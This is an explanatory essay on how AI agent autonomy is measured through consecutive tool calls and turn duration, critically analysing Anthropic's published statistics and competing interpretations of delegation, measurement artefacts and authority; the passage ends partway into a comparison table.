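# Consecutive tool calls and unsupervised run length as measures of AI agent autonomy

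## What a turn, a tool call and a run are

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to edit files, run commands or search the web. Each use of a tool is a tool call. After a person sets a task, the agent makes tool calls until it stops or the person steps in. Companies that run agents record all of this automatically. People use these records to measure run length, which is how far an agent goes without human input, either by the number of tool calls it makes in a row or by the time it works. They often cite both measures as evidence that agents are becoming more autonomous.

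The most quoted figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its December 2025 study of its own staff, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, found that the longest series of consecutive tool calls in a conversation rose from an average of 9.8 in February 2025 to 21.2 in August. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured elapsed time across all users of Claude Code. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for the length of a stretch of work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds.

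### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. When it "runs" a command, it writes out a request in an agreed format, and a separate program, the harness, runs the command and hands back the output. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* boils the arrangement down to six lines of code. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives the fuller version for Codex, the coding agent that he works on at OpenAI:

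1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new message.
2. The model takes in the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which again either requests a tool or writes to the user.
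5. When the model produces a message and no further request, the loop ends and the user can type again.

These steps don't set how many times the loop repeats, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it finishes. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the company's Copilot agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical": it runs what the model requests and calls the model again. So the model's output normally determines when the work stops. A person can also interrupt the loop, and a developer can set a limit on round trips or spending that stops it at whatever point it has reached.

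In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model requests the test command and gets back three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, the source and its tests. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes, and it closes with a sentence reporting the fix. The example contains one human message and five tool calls. The model makes four passes, one to request the first call, two to request two calls each, and one to write the closing sentence.

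### Where a turn begins and ends

The useful unit for studying autonomy is the turn, which is everything an agent does between one human message and the moment it stops or someone stops it. A session is a whole conversation of one or more turns, and a transcript is its stored record. Anthropic timed turns in this sense, from when Claude starts working until it finishes the task, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on usage records from Claude Code, also treats human input as the boundary of a turn.

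Software documentation often uses "turn" for something much smaller. GitHub's page and Anthropic's developer guide both call each pass of the loop a turn, so the test-fixing case has four turns by the guide's count and one by the count in Anthropic's autonomy study. A developer who caps an agent at 30 turns allows it 30 rounds of tool use, which may all follow from a single human message.

Even people who use "turn" for the larger unit differ on where it begins and ends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. It ends a turn only when the agent delivers a response, so a clarifying question along the way leaves the turn open, whereas Anthropic's rule ends the turn at the question. Shi shows, in a walkthrough of the Codex source code, that a user can also add an instruction without ending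 the current turn, and the harness passes it to the model at the next safe point. In the unattended mode of GitHub's agent, the harness writes an artificial user message if the model stops before marking the task complete, and the loop starts again. A program that splits the log at every user message would count that message as a human intervention, even though no human was present.

Analysts working from raw records have to make such choices themselves. Anthropic's guide to monitoring Claude Code describes traces in which each user prompt opens a top-level record, with the model requests and tool calls that follow filed beneath it. The traces record time spent waiting for a person's permission separately from the time a tool takes to execute. If the agent starts a second agent, the second agent's calls are filed under the call that launched it. Whether to include the waiting time in the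 duration and the second agent's calls in the count depends on the purpose of the measurement.

### Five measures and an example session

Consider an invented session with a coding agent. The user sends three messages, and each opens a turn that the agent completes without interruption.

| Turn | Tool calls | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 40 seconds |
| B | 24 | 52 minutes |
| C | 6 | 2 minutes |

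Let n be the number of turns in the session and kᵢ the number of tool calls in turn i. Let sᵢ and eᵢ be the clock times at which turn i starts and ends. The common measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Example session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean tool calls per turn | (k₁ + … + kₙ) / n | 33 / 3 = 11 |
| Longest unbroken series of calls | max(k₁, …, kₙ) | 24 |
| Tool calls per session | k₁ + … + kₙ | 33 |
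| Turn duration | dᵢ = eᵢ − sᵢ | 40 seconds; 52 minutes; 2 minutes |
| Human interventions per session | messages after the opening one, n − 1 | 2 |

Of the three call counts, the session total is the least connected with autonomy. It adds up calls from every turn, however often the user came back, so a session of 33 turns with one call each would also score 33. The longest series counts calls within a single turn, but it covers only one turn from each session.

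The rise from 9.8 to 21.2 in Anthropic's staff study is in the longest series of tool calls in each session, averaged over sessions. If Mⱼ is the longest series in session j, and there are m sessions, the published figure is (M₁ + … + Mₘ) / m. Suppose we add a second session to the example, with two turns of 2 and 4 calls. The longest series are then 24 and 4, which average 14, while the mean over all five turns is 39 / 5 = 7.8. The typical turn in Anthropic's sessions was presumably a good deal shorter than 21.2 calls.

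Human interventions can be counted in different ways. The formula in the table counts an interruption and the new instruction after it as one event and ignores approvals, while a stricter count would include every approval. Anthropic's staff study reported that human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August. The 2026 study reported that human interventions per session, again among Anthropic's staff, fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December. If interventions were human turns minus the opening message, the August figure for interventions would be lower than the figure for turns, but it is higher. The two series must use different counting rules or different samples, so they can't be combined into one decline from 6.2 to 3.3.

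### One log, two headlines

Turn durations are very uneven, so the choice of summary statistic matters a great deal. Half the turns are shorter than the median and half are longer. Only one turn in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile. In the example, the turns last 40 seconds, 2 minutes and 52 minutes, so the median is 2 minutes. Three turns are far too few to estimate a 99.9th percentile, so we use the maximum, 52 minutes, instead. The mean is a little over 18 minutes, which is not close to any of the three durations.

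A company could truthfully report from this log that its agent typically works for two minutes before returning to the user, or that it worked for 52 minutes with no human input. The longer figure comes from turn B, which is one of the three turns but accounts for 73 per cent of the tool calls and 95 per cent of the agent's running time. The median is the better guide to how long a user can expect to wait after pressing Enter, but someone studying where the agent's hours go would look mainly at turn B.

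The measures can also diverge over time. If the user repeats the session a month later and turn B takes 48 calls and 104 minutes, with A and C unchanged, the longest turn doubles and the mean number of calls rises from 11 to 19, but the median duration stays at 2 minutes. Anthropic found much the same pattern in Claude Code at the end of 2025. The median duration varied between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th held roughly steady, while the 99.9th nearly doubled.

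The large gap between the median and the longest turns also appears outside Anthropic's own records. For the Claude Code sessions in their open collection, Baumann and colleagues report a median turn of about 20 seconds and a 90th percentile under a minute and a half. The 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes, about 165 times the median. A writer could therefore accurately cite either "20 seconds" or "almost an hour" from the same dataset.

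The rule for ending a turn can also change these statistics, sometimes in a surprising direction. Suppose that halfway through turn B the agent had asked the user a question and received an instant reply. Under the rule of Baumann and colleagues, nothing changes. Under Anthropic's rule, turn B becomes two turns of 12 calls and 26 minutes each. The longest series drops from 24 calls to 12 and the longest turn from 52 minutes to 26, as one would expect when a person is more involved. But the session now has four turns, of 40 seconds, 2 minutes, 26 minutes and 26 minutes, so its median rises from 2 minutes to 14. More human contact can therefore raise the median if it splits a very long turn into pieces that are still long. The total stays at 33 calls. Anyone comparing run lengths across two products needs to check the stopping rule first.

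### What "autonomy" means

These quantities describe the number and timing of events in a log. Autonomy is a broader idea, which Anthropic defined only informally in February 2026 as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. The range runs from an agent that does exactly what a person has explicitly asked for to one that chooses its own aims and methods with almost no human involvement. Anthropic called turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

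On this definition, autonomy is a property of a deployment rather than a model. It depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the designers set up the product. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on auto-approve, which lets actions go ahead without a request. The same model, given the same task, can therefore have more autonomy on one person's machine than on another's. A figure such as "45 minutes of autonomy" should be attributed to the deployment, not to the model alone.

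The definition also has two parts, direction and oversight, and run length tracks neither closely. In Turn B, the agent could have been following 24 steps that the user wrote out in advance, and the run would be long even though the agent decided almost nothing. The user might also have watched the screen for all 52 minutes, ready to interrupt but seeing no reason to, and the record would be the same if the user had been away.

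In its study, Anthropic also measured autonomy without using run length. Many customers build their own agents on Claude and reach it through an API, a channel for requests from other software, and Anthropic cannot reliably link those requests into sessions. It therefore had Claude rate individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent appeared to be operating, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether a system was still running scored 8.0, among the highest averages in the study, although such a check can be a very small job. The ratings are Claude's judgments, and Anthropic considers them more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measurements. They are meant to assess independence directly, whereas run length captures only its possible effects.

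People who accept the same logs hold three broad views of what the growth in run length means. On the delegation view, longer runs show that people are handing agents more work and stepping in less often. On the measurement view, much of the rise comes from changes in who uses the product, how fast the agent works and which statistic the company reports. On the authority view, run length matters less than what the agent can do and decide without a person's consent.

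## The case that longer runs show people delegating more

On the delegation view, runs get longer because people learn what an agent can do and give it larger jobs. Anthropic has made this case most fully, first with records from its own staff and later from all interactive users of Claude Code.

### Harder tasks with fewer messages

Anthropic (2025) used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 Claude Code transcripts that its staff produced in February and August 2025. It compared the two months and rated the difficulty of each transcript's task from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work).

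| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task complexity, 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest series of tool calls | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Tasks rated around 3.2 included tracking down Python import errors, while those around 3.8 included building a caching system, which stores results for reuse. The kind of work also changed, with work on new features rising from 14 to 37 per cent of usage and design or planning from 1 to 10 per cent.

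The case depends on these changes happening together. Tasks became harder while staff sent fewer messages, so Anthropic concluded that engineers were delegating more complex work and that Claude required less oversight. If staff had only sent fewer messages, they might have switched to easier tasks, and longer series of tool calls alone might have meant that Claude was taking more steps to do the same work.

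Anthropic also surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and their accounts suggest how this came about. Many had started with simple requests and handed over harder ones as their trust grew. One engineer compared it to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Staff preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, low-stakes, or boring. They mostly kept design decisions for themselves, though many said what they kept changed as models improved.

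On average, staff said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. These answers are compatible because an engineer can let Claude make twenty tool calls and then read every line of the result. Staff were delegating the steps but still checking them. Their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond, so the interviews are better evidence of how trust developed than of how much staff came to trust Claude.

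### What the doubling consists of

The best-known number from the staff study, 21.2, is an average of maxima. But Anthropic wrote in its list of key findings that Claude Code "generally handles around 20" actions before needing human input, which makes the number sound like the length of an ordinary series.

Part of the rise follows from the drop in human turns, from 6.2 per session in February to 4.1 in August. If the number of tool calls per session had stayed the same, the mean number of calls per turn would still have risen by a factor of 6.2 / 4.1, or about 1.5.

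The longest series grew more than that, by a factor of 21.2 / 9.8 ≈ 2.16. If it grew in proportion to the mean, sessions must also have contained about 2.16 / 1.51 = 1.43 times as many tool calls.

That estimate may well be too low. A session with six turns has more chances of producing an unusually long one than a session with four, so its longest turn tends to be further above the mean. If the number of calls per turn follows an exponential distribution, with longer turns steadily rarer, the longest of n turns averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the mean. That is 2.45 times the mean for six turns and 2.08 times for four. February's average maximum of 9.8 would then imply about 4 calls per turn and 24 per session, and August's 21.2 would imply about 10 per turn and 41 per session. Real turns probably vary more in length than this, so the numbers are only illustrative. But on either calculation,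 sessions in August contained many more tool calls than sessions in February, and fewer human messages can't explain that increase.

Advocates of the delegation view would naturally explain the rise in consecutive tool calls by saying that staff were setting bigger tasks, which fits the rise in rated complexity. But a model that reads more files or runs the tests more often would also make more calls on a task of the same size. Anthropic's averages pool tasks of every kind, so they don't separate these explanations. February 2025 is also an unusual baseline, because Claude Code came out as a research preview that month, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI's role in the company's own research. Some of the later change must reflect people getting used to a new tool. This is compatible with the delegation view, since learning to delegate includes learning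 when to leave an agent alone.

### The longest turns across all users

Anthropic's staff are unusual users, with early access to the tools and a professional interest in them. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic avoided that problem by timing the turns of everyone who used Claude Code interactively.

Anthropic was not surprised that the median turn length held steady at about 45 seconds, because a fast-growing product has many new users, who are less likely to give an agent much latitude. It looked for change in the longest turns, which it thought came from the most ambitious uses. The seven-day rolling average of the 99.9th percentile began rising in late September 2025 and passed 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell, and Anthropic reported it as about 42 minutes in the February publication.

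Turns of this length are rare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical session, so one turn in a thousand is roughly one every 250 sessions. A fairly small group of heavy users could produce most of them. Anthropic nevertheless described the longest turns as pointing to "where autonomy is heading", which predicts that other users will follow. The stable median showed no sign of this by January.

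The rise in minutes may understate the rise in delegated work, because more capable models can finish the same job sooner and an agent that starts subagents can do several parts of a job at once. If Claude Code had become 25 per cent faster between October and January, for example, a 45-minute turn in January would have contained as much work as a 56-minute turn in October. For the longest turns to lengthen despite such gains, people would have had to increase the size of their tasks faster than the software sped up. However, Anthropic did not measure these effects separately and described turn duration as their net result.

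Anthropic offered two explanations for the decline in the 99.9th percentile run length after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions. People also returned from holiday and may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. If such changes in users or projects can lower the percentile without anyone trusting Claude less, they can also raise it, and the early January peak came when Anthropic thought people were busy with hobby projects.

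### Fewer interventions and better results

Anthropic's best evidence against the possibility that longer turns reflect inattention comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. If staff had merely become careless, their results would probably have got worse. Claude itself sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task had succeeded.

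The pattern continued into 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimated that it would normally have taken two to three days.

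This is good evidence that staff had reasons to step in less, but the two pieces of evidence are not independent. For the 2026 figures, a Claude model counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded "without requiring corrections", so more sessions can qualify when users make fewer corrections. If an engineer overlooks an error and leaves it uncorrected, the model could rate the session more favorably unless it detects the error itself. A stronger test would check the finished work later, for example by counting how often someone had to repair or remove the code.

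### From a smooth rise to a deployment overhang

Anthropic drew a larger conclusion from the February study, which was that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If model capability alone determined how long Claude worked, the longest turns would have jumped in length with each new model.
2. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases instead.
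3. Something besides capability must therefore have contributed. Anthropic suggested that heavy users were building trust, that they were trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving.
4. Since turns became longer without a matching jump in capability, existing models must have been able to work for longer than they had been doing.

Anthropic calls this unused ability a "deployment overhang". If it exists, run length could keep growing even if companies stopped releasing better models, because users would still be giving existing models more of the work they can already do. Anthropic also cited as support the staff results and much longer task estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, but warned that METR's figures are not directly comparable with its own.

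The smooth increase in run length is some evidence that people are delegating more. A seven-day average would spread a sudden jump over a week, but the jump would still be visible in a chart covering several months. People also turn on auto-approve more often as they gain experience with Claude Code, which is separate evidence of growing trust.

However, a gain in capability can also appear gradually. Users may take weeks to discover that a new model can do a job the old one could not, and they don't all discover it on the same day. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic describes as its best model in November 2025, was released in the middle of the rise. If people gradually gave it larger tasks over the next two months, the longest turns would have risen smoothly even though the new model was the underlying cause. Trust would also have grown, but because the model had improved.

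Observers describe the later part of the curve differently. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter article from the time of the study's publication, mentions a rebound after the January dip with the release of Opus 4.6, which one would expect if capability mattered a great deal. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes only a slight decline from mid-January, and Anthropic's own text doesn't mention a rebound either. One newsletter's reading of a chart is weak evidence against the smoothness argument, but the curve is clearly less smooth after January than during the earlier rise.

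The weakest step is the last one, from longer turns to the claim that models could have handled more autonomy. A turn's length doesn't show whether the work was any good. If a user lets Claude run for 45 minutes and then throws the result away, that turn raises the 99.9th percentile just as much as a success does. To establish an overhang, Anthropic would need to know how the long turns ended and what would have happened in the shorter ones if people had left Claude alone.

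The short median is weak evidence of how much people are willing to delegate. A person who asks what a function does may get a complete answer in 45 seconds, and trusting the agent more wouldn't make that turn longer. It would therefore be wrong to treat the difference between 45 seconds and 45 minutes as autonomy that people are withholding.

Anthropic's later success figures weaken the claim of a large overhang for the most difficult work. If Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026 after a rise of 50 points in six months, its success rate around November 2025 was about 26 per cent. That was the middle of the period when Anthropic inferred the overhang, and roughly three in four of these sessions fell short of clear success or needed corrections, so engineers had good reason to watch Claude closely on such tasks. There may still have been an overhang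 on more routine tasks, which an experiment could test by letting Claude run longer on a random selection of them and comparing the results.

### Later measures of delegation

Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise tests the delegation view more directly, though it does not continue the series of longest turns. It covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The model separated planning decisions, such as what to build and when the job is done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

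People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. A single prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn in sessions where the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

This is probably the best evidence that run length is related to delegation, because Anthropic identified who was making the decisions from the session's content, not its length. But length is a rough guide, since the number of actions only doubles between sessions where the user controls even the details and sessions where Claude does most of the planning. Differences in the task could easily explain a gap of that size, and Anthropic's comparison does not establish that giving Claude more decisions caused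 the longer turns.

The study also found that people who know more about the subject of a task get more work from each prompt. Novices' prompts typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Each step up Anthropic's five-point expertise scale was still associated with 9 per cent more actions in a regression that controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. That compounds to about 41 per cent over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a raw difference in actions of 140 per cent. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use.

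The remaining difference is consistent with people delegating more once they know what to ask for and how to check it. But Anthropic's classifier identified experts partly by how precisely they framed their instructions. A precise instruction can keep an agent working for a long time while leaving it little to decide, so a longer run may reflect better instructions without the agent having any more discretion.

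By September 2026, Anthropic was also publishing a measure of delegation that doesn't use run length. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index that rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. A two-minute job that Claude mostly completed from a brief request could rate higher on this index than an hour-long job done under close human direction.

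## The case that the numbers reflect users, speed and choice of statistic

On the measurement view, run length can rise or fall without anyone delegating more or less. The length of a turn depends on who the user is, what they ask for, how fast the model writes and how the harness is built, so a change in any of these can change the published figures. Anthropic concedes that turn duration is the net result of several such factors. It is still unclear how much of the change since autumn 2025 they explain.

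### A changing mix of users

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of existing users' turns last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile of their turn lengths is 45 minutes. New users then join and produce the same number of turns, but only 0.02 per cent of their turns last that long.

| Group | Turns | Longer than 45 minutes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing users | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
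| Newcomers | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| Everyone | 2,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.06% |

Only 0.06 per cent of all turns now exceed 45 minutes, so the overall 99.9th percentile is below 45 minutes, even though every existing user behaves as before.

How much lower depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. In Jellyfish Research's Claude Code data, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes, and the 99.9th, which a tenth as many turns exceed, was 94 minutes, or about 3.5 times as long. If Anthropic's data followed the same pattern, the overall percentile would be 45 × 0.6^0.54, or about 34 minutes, where 0.54 is the base-10 logarithm of 3.5.

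Something like this may have happened after mid-January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile fell to about 42 minutes as the number of Claude Code users doubled. On the assumptions above, newcomers would have needed to supply only about 15 per cent of all turns to cause that drop. That is plausible, because new users probably use the product less than people who already rely on it.

But the same effect could also have hidden a rise. If newcomers supplied half of all turns, the percentile should have fallen to 34 minutes. It could have stayed at 42 only if existing users' 99.9th percentile had risen to about 57. We therefore can't tell from the dip whether existing users were delegating more, less or the same amount.

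The earlier rise is harder to explain this way. For the 99.9th percentile to go from 25 to 45 minutes, the share of turns above any given length in the tail must roughly triple. With the two groups in the table, the heavier users' share of all turns would have to rise from about 10 per cent to about 80 per cent, at a time when the product was attracting many beginners.

However, long turns may be far more concentrated than in the table. If a few power users pass some length in 2 per cent of their turns and everyone else does so in 0.02 per cent, the overall share of long turns triples when the power users go from 1 to 5 per cent of all turns. That could happen if some enthusiasts joined or had more free time over the holidays. This explanation of the rise works only if a small group produces most of the long turns, which Anthropic could check by counting the accounts behind them.

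Changes in who uses a model could produce a pattern seen in Jellyfish's figures. When people began adopting Opus 4.7, its 99.9th percentile spiked above 150 minutes and then settled near 90, within the range of 70 to 100 minutes for Opus 4.6. Jellyfish attributes this to people exploring a new model until they learn how long it can run. It may also be that the keenest users switched first and the figure fell as everyone else followed.

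The same problem affects evidence about experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent by 750 sessions, and inferred that trust builds gradually. But people with 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so the rate could double without anyone changing their habits. This would happen if a fifth of newcomers always used auto-approve, the rest never did, and the first group were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Some real learning seems likely, but comparing people at different stages can't measure it.

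The mix of work also changed. In Anthropic's study of expertise, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. If these kinds of work have different typical run lengths, the overall figure will change even if people handle each kind as they did before. I wouldn't call all of that change a distortion, though, because someone who starts giving Claude their deployments has delegated something new.

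### The effect of model speed

Anthropic's Fast Mode setting for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 45 / 2.5 = 18 minutes in Fast Mode. If half of the turn were spent waiting for tests and other programs, only the other half would speed up, and the turn would take 22.5 + 22.5 / 2.5 = 31.5 minutes. The run length falls by 60 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, although the user made the same request and the agent took the same steps. Fast Mode was still new when Anthropic published its study in February, so it probably contributed little to a dip that began in mid-January.

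Hardware can make a much larger difference. In a Hacker News discussion of the study, a commenter called Havoc wrote that a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, would need over six hours for a job that hardware from the AI chip company Groq could do in 20 seconds. The agent on the Raspberry Pi would look about a thousand times more autonomous if elapsed time were the only measure.

Another commenter, dcre, replied that Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all write at similar speeds. Dcre gave no measurements, but if this is right, writing speed is a poor explanation for the rise within Claude Code. Differences in speed would still be a good reason not to compare run lengths across companies.

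Models also differ in how much they write. Latent Space reported measurements by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, in which Sonnet 4.6 produced about 74 million tokens (short pieces of text) on a set of tests, compared with about 25 million for Sonnet 4.5. At the same writing speed, the newer model would take about three times as long to generate its output. It also scored higher, so the extra text may well have been useful, but both models had the same tasks. The 4.6 models came too late to explain the rise up to January, but longer output could have contributed to the rebound that Latent Space described after the release of Opus 4.6.

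The harness also affects how long a run takes. Latent Space mentions a side-by-side test in which Opus 4.6 finished in 9 seconds in one harness and 16 seconds in Claude Code. This was one short demonstration, so the ratio may be quite different for long turns.

Counting tool calls avoids most of these problems, because running the same 24 calls on a faster machine doesn't change the count. Speed therefore can't have directly caused the doubling in Anthropic's staff study, which counted calls. It could have had an indirect effect, because people lose patience with slow agents. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify the reasons for human interruptions, 17 per cent were cases where Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. A faster model might avoid some of those interruptions and make more calls in a row, even if users trusted it no more. Greater speed would then shorten runs in minutes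 but lengthen them in tool calls.

### One turn in a thousand

Most of the growth in Claude Code's turn length took place within the longest 1 per cent of turns. The thousand longest turns in a million could come from a thousand people who each had one, which would mean that many users occasionally hand over a long job. They could also come from ten people who each had a hundred, in which case the figure would mostly reflect the habits of those ten.

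Several Hacker News commenters objected to the choice of this statistic. One, dmbche, called it cherry-picking because Anthropic had taken a short period and the longest 0.1 per cent of turns without showing that time measures autonomy. Another, louiereederson, thought the lack of a clear trend in the lower percentiles made the result more suspect, and suggested looking at the percentiles separately for groups of people who joined at different times.

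The charge of cherry-picking is partly unfair, since Anthropic reported the stable median alongside the rise and put other percentiles in an appendix. A commenter called bpodgursky supported Anthropic's focus on the longest, most ambitious turns. Most of bpodgursky's own requests were quick questions or tiny bug fixes, with an occasional task of 30 to 45 minutes, so a median would mostly reflect the small jobs.

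I think this justifies studying long turns, but not relying on a single percentile. Growth that also appeared at the 99th and 99.5th percentiles would be much less likely to come from a handful of accounts. A turn can also be long without the task being ambitious, for instance if the agent spends most of it waiting for another program.

The usual alternatives also have problems. If 990 of 1,000 turns last one minute, nine last 20 minutes and one lasts 25 minutes, the mean is about 72 seconds. If the longest turn grows from 25 to 45 minutes, the mean rises by only about a second, and someone watching it would probably miss the change. But if someone leaves that turn running for 20 hours, that one turn roughly doubles the mean.

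The median is one minute in all of these cases. A median can also stay flat because two changes cancel out, such as faster models and larger requests. The steady 45-second median in Claude Code therefore doesn't prove that people used it in the same way throughout.

The maximum is probably the worst statistic for tracking a trend, because the longest turn on record tends to get longer as more turns are recorded. If turns become rarer with length at the rate seen in Jellyfish's data, doubling the number of turns makes the longest about 1.5 times as long. A company with a fast-growing product can therefore keep announcing record runs even if its users' habits don't change.

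### Data that would answer the objection

Following the same people over time would remove much of the uncertainty about user mix. In the example with newcomers, it would have shown that the existing users' 99.9th percentile stayed at 45 minutes. Anthropic could do this because it can link a user's activity across Claude Code sessions. The main text of its February study already breaks down auto-approval and interruptions by experience, but not turn duration.

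Outside researchers have access to less data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups received summaries of user conversations but not the conversations. Each study drew its own random sample from a fixed period. Separate samples make it harder for an outsider to identify people by combining studies, but researchers also can't follow the same users from one study to the next.

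METR, one of the three groups, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations in April and May 2026. The period included a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after it. A short window leaves less time for the user base to change, though the most enthusiastic users may still move to a new model first.

Comparing tasks of the same type and size would control for changes in the work, but analysts would need an estimate of task size that doesn't depend on how long the agent ran. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tests one method, in which a language model reads a transcript and estimates how long a person would have needed without AI. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, with occasional larger misses. That is accurate enough to tell a ten-minute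 fix from a day's work, but not to detect a 30 per cent difference between two transcripts. Averages over thousands of transcripts could be more precise if the model's errors stayed consistent over time.

However, giving an agent larger tasks is one of the main ways to delegate more, and holding task size fixed would hide this. Analysts would need to track run length on tasks of a given size to see the effects of speed and of how the model works, and average task size to see whether people were asking for more.

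Anthropic's expertise study has a rough version of the second measure, an estimate of what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. A shift towards more expensive kinds of work can't fully explain this, because the estimate also rose within individual kinds of work, by 43 per cent for building software, 34 per cent for operating it and 32 per cent for fixing it. I find this more persuasive evidence of growing delegation than the 99.9th percentile, although the price estimates are coarse and the users also changed over those months.

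Publishing the full range of percentiles would help settle the dispute over the longest turns. Zed makes a code editor that supports agents from many companies, and its *Agent Metrics* gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of turn time among users who agreed to share data. For six of the agents it covers, the medians range from 41 to 63 seconds and the 90th percentiles from about four to seven minutes. These figures are useful for judging how long an ordinary user waits, but they don't cover the turns where Anthropic found growth, which are well above the 90th percentile.

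The University of Washington's SyFI Trace Atlas goes further and reports the mean, percentiles up to the 99th and the maximum. It also explains that its timings include time spent waiting for tools but exclude time spent waiting for the next human message. For Claude Code, the most useful addition would be the 99th, 99.5th and 99.9th percentiles for each cohort, with the number of accounts that produced the longest turns.

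## The case that authority matters more than length

Even a full set of percentiles for every group of users would not show what an agent could do while it ran, which is the main question on the authority view. On this view, autonomy is delegated authority, meaning what an agent is permitted and able to do and decide without a person's consent. An agent could therefore have very little autonomy during an all-night run and a great deal during a two-second one.

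The link between autonomy and time comes partly from robotics, where autonomy is commonly defined as the ability to operate without a human operator for a long period. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from that definition but drop the reference to time, defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Time works reasonably well as a measure for a robot whose equipment and surroundings stay the same, but a software agent can gain access to a bank account between one run and the next, so two runs of the same length can involve very different authority.

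### Four things that autonomy can mean

When arguing about autonomy, people often conflate four properties of an agent's work. Duration is how long the agent works, or how many tool calls it makes, before a person steps in. Breadth of permissions is the range of files, accounts and programs it can use. Freedom over goals and methods is how much it decides for itself, from which command to run up to which problem to work on. Reversibility is whether someone can undo its actions, and how much effort or money that would take.

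A timing log records only duration. An analyst has to check the harness's settings and any passwords the agent holds to find out how broad its permissions are, and compare the user's instructions with what the agent did to judge how much freedom it had. Whether an action can be undone often depends on things outside the software, such as whether a bank will return a payment.

Suppose a developer leaves an agent overnight to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails. It works on a copy of the code, on a machine with no network connection. In the morning the developer can keep the good fixes and delete the rest. A second agent handles invoices for a small firm. It reads an invoice, decides it is genuine and pays it from the firm's account.

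| | Overnight test run | Single payment |
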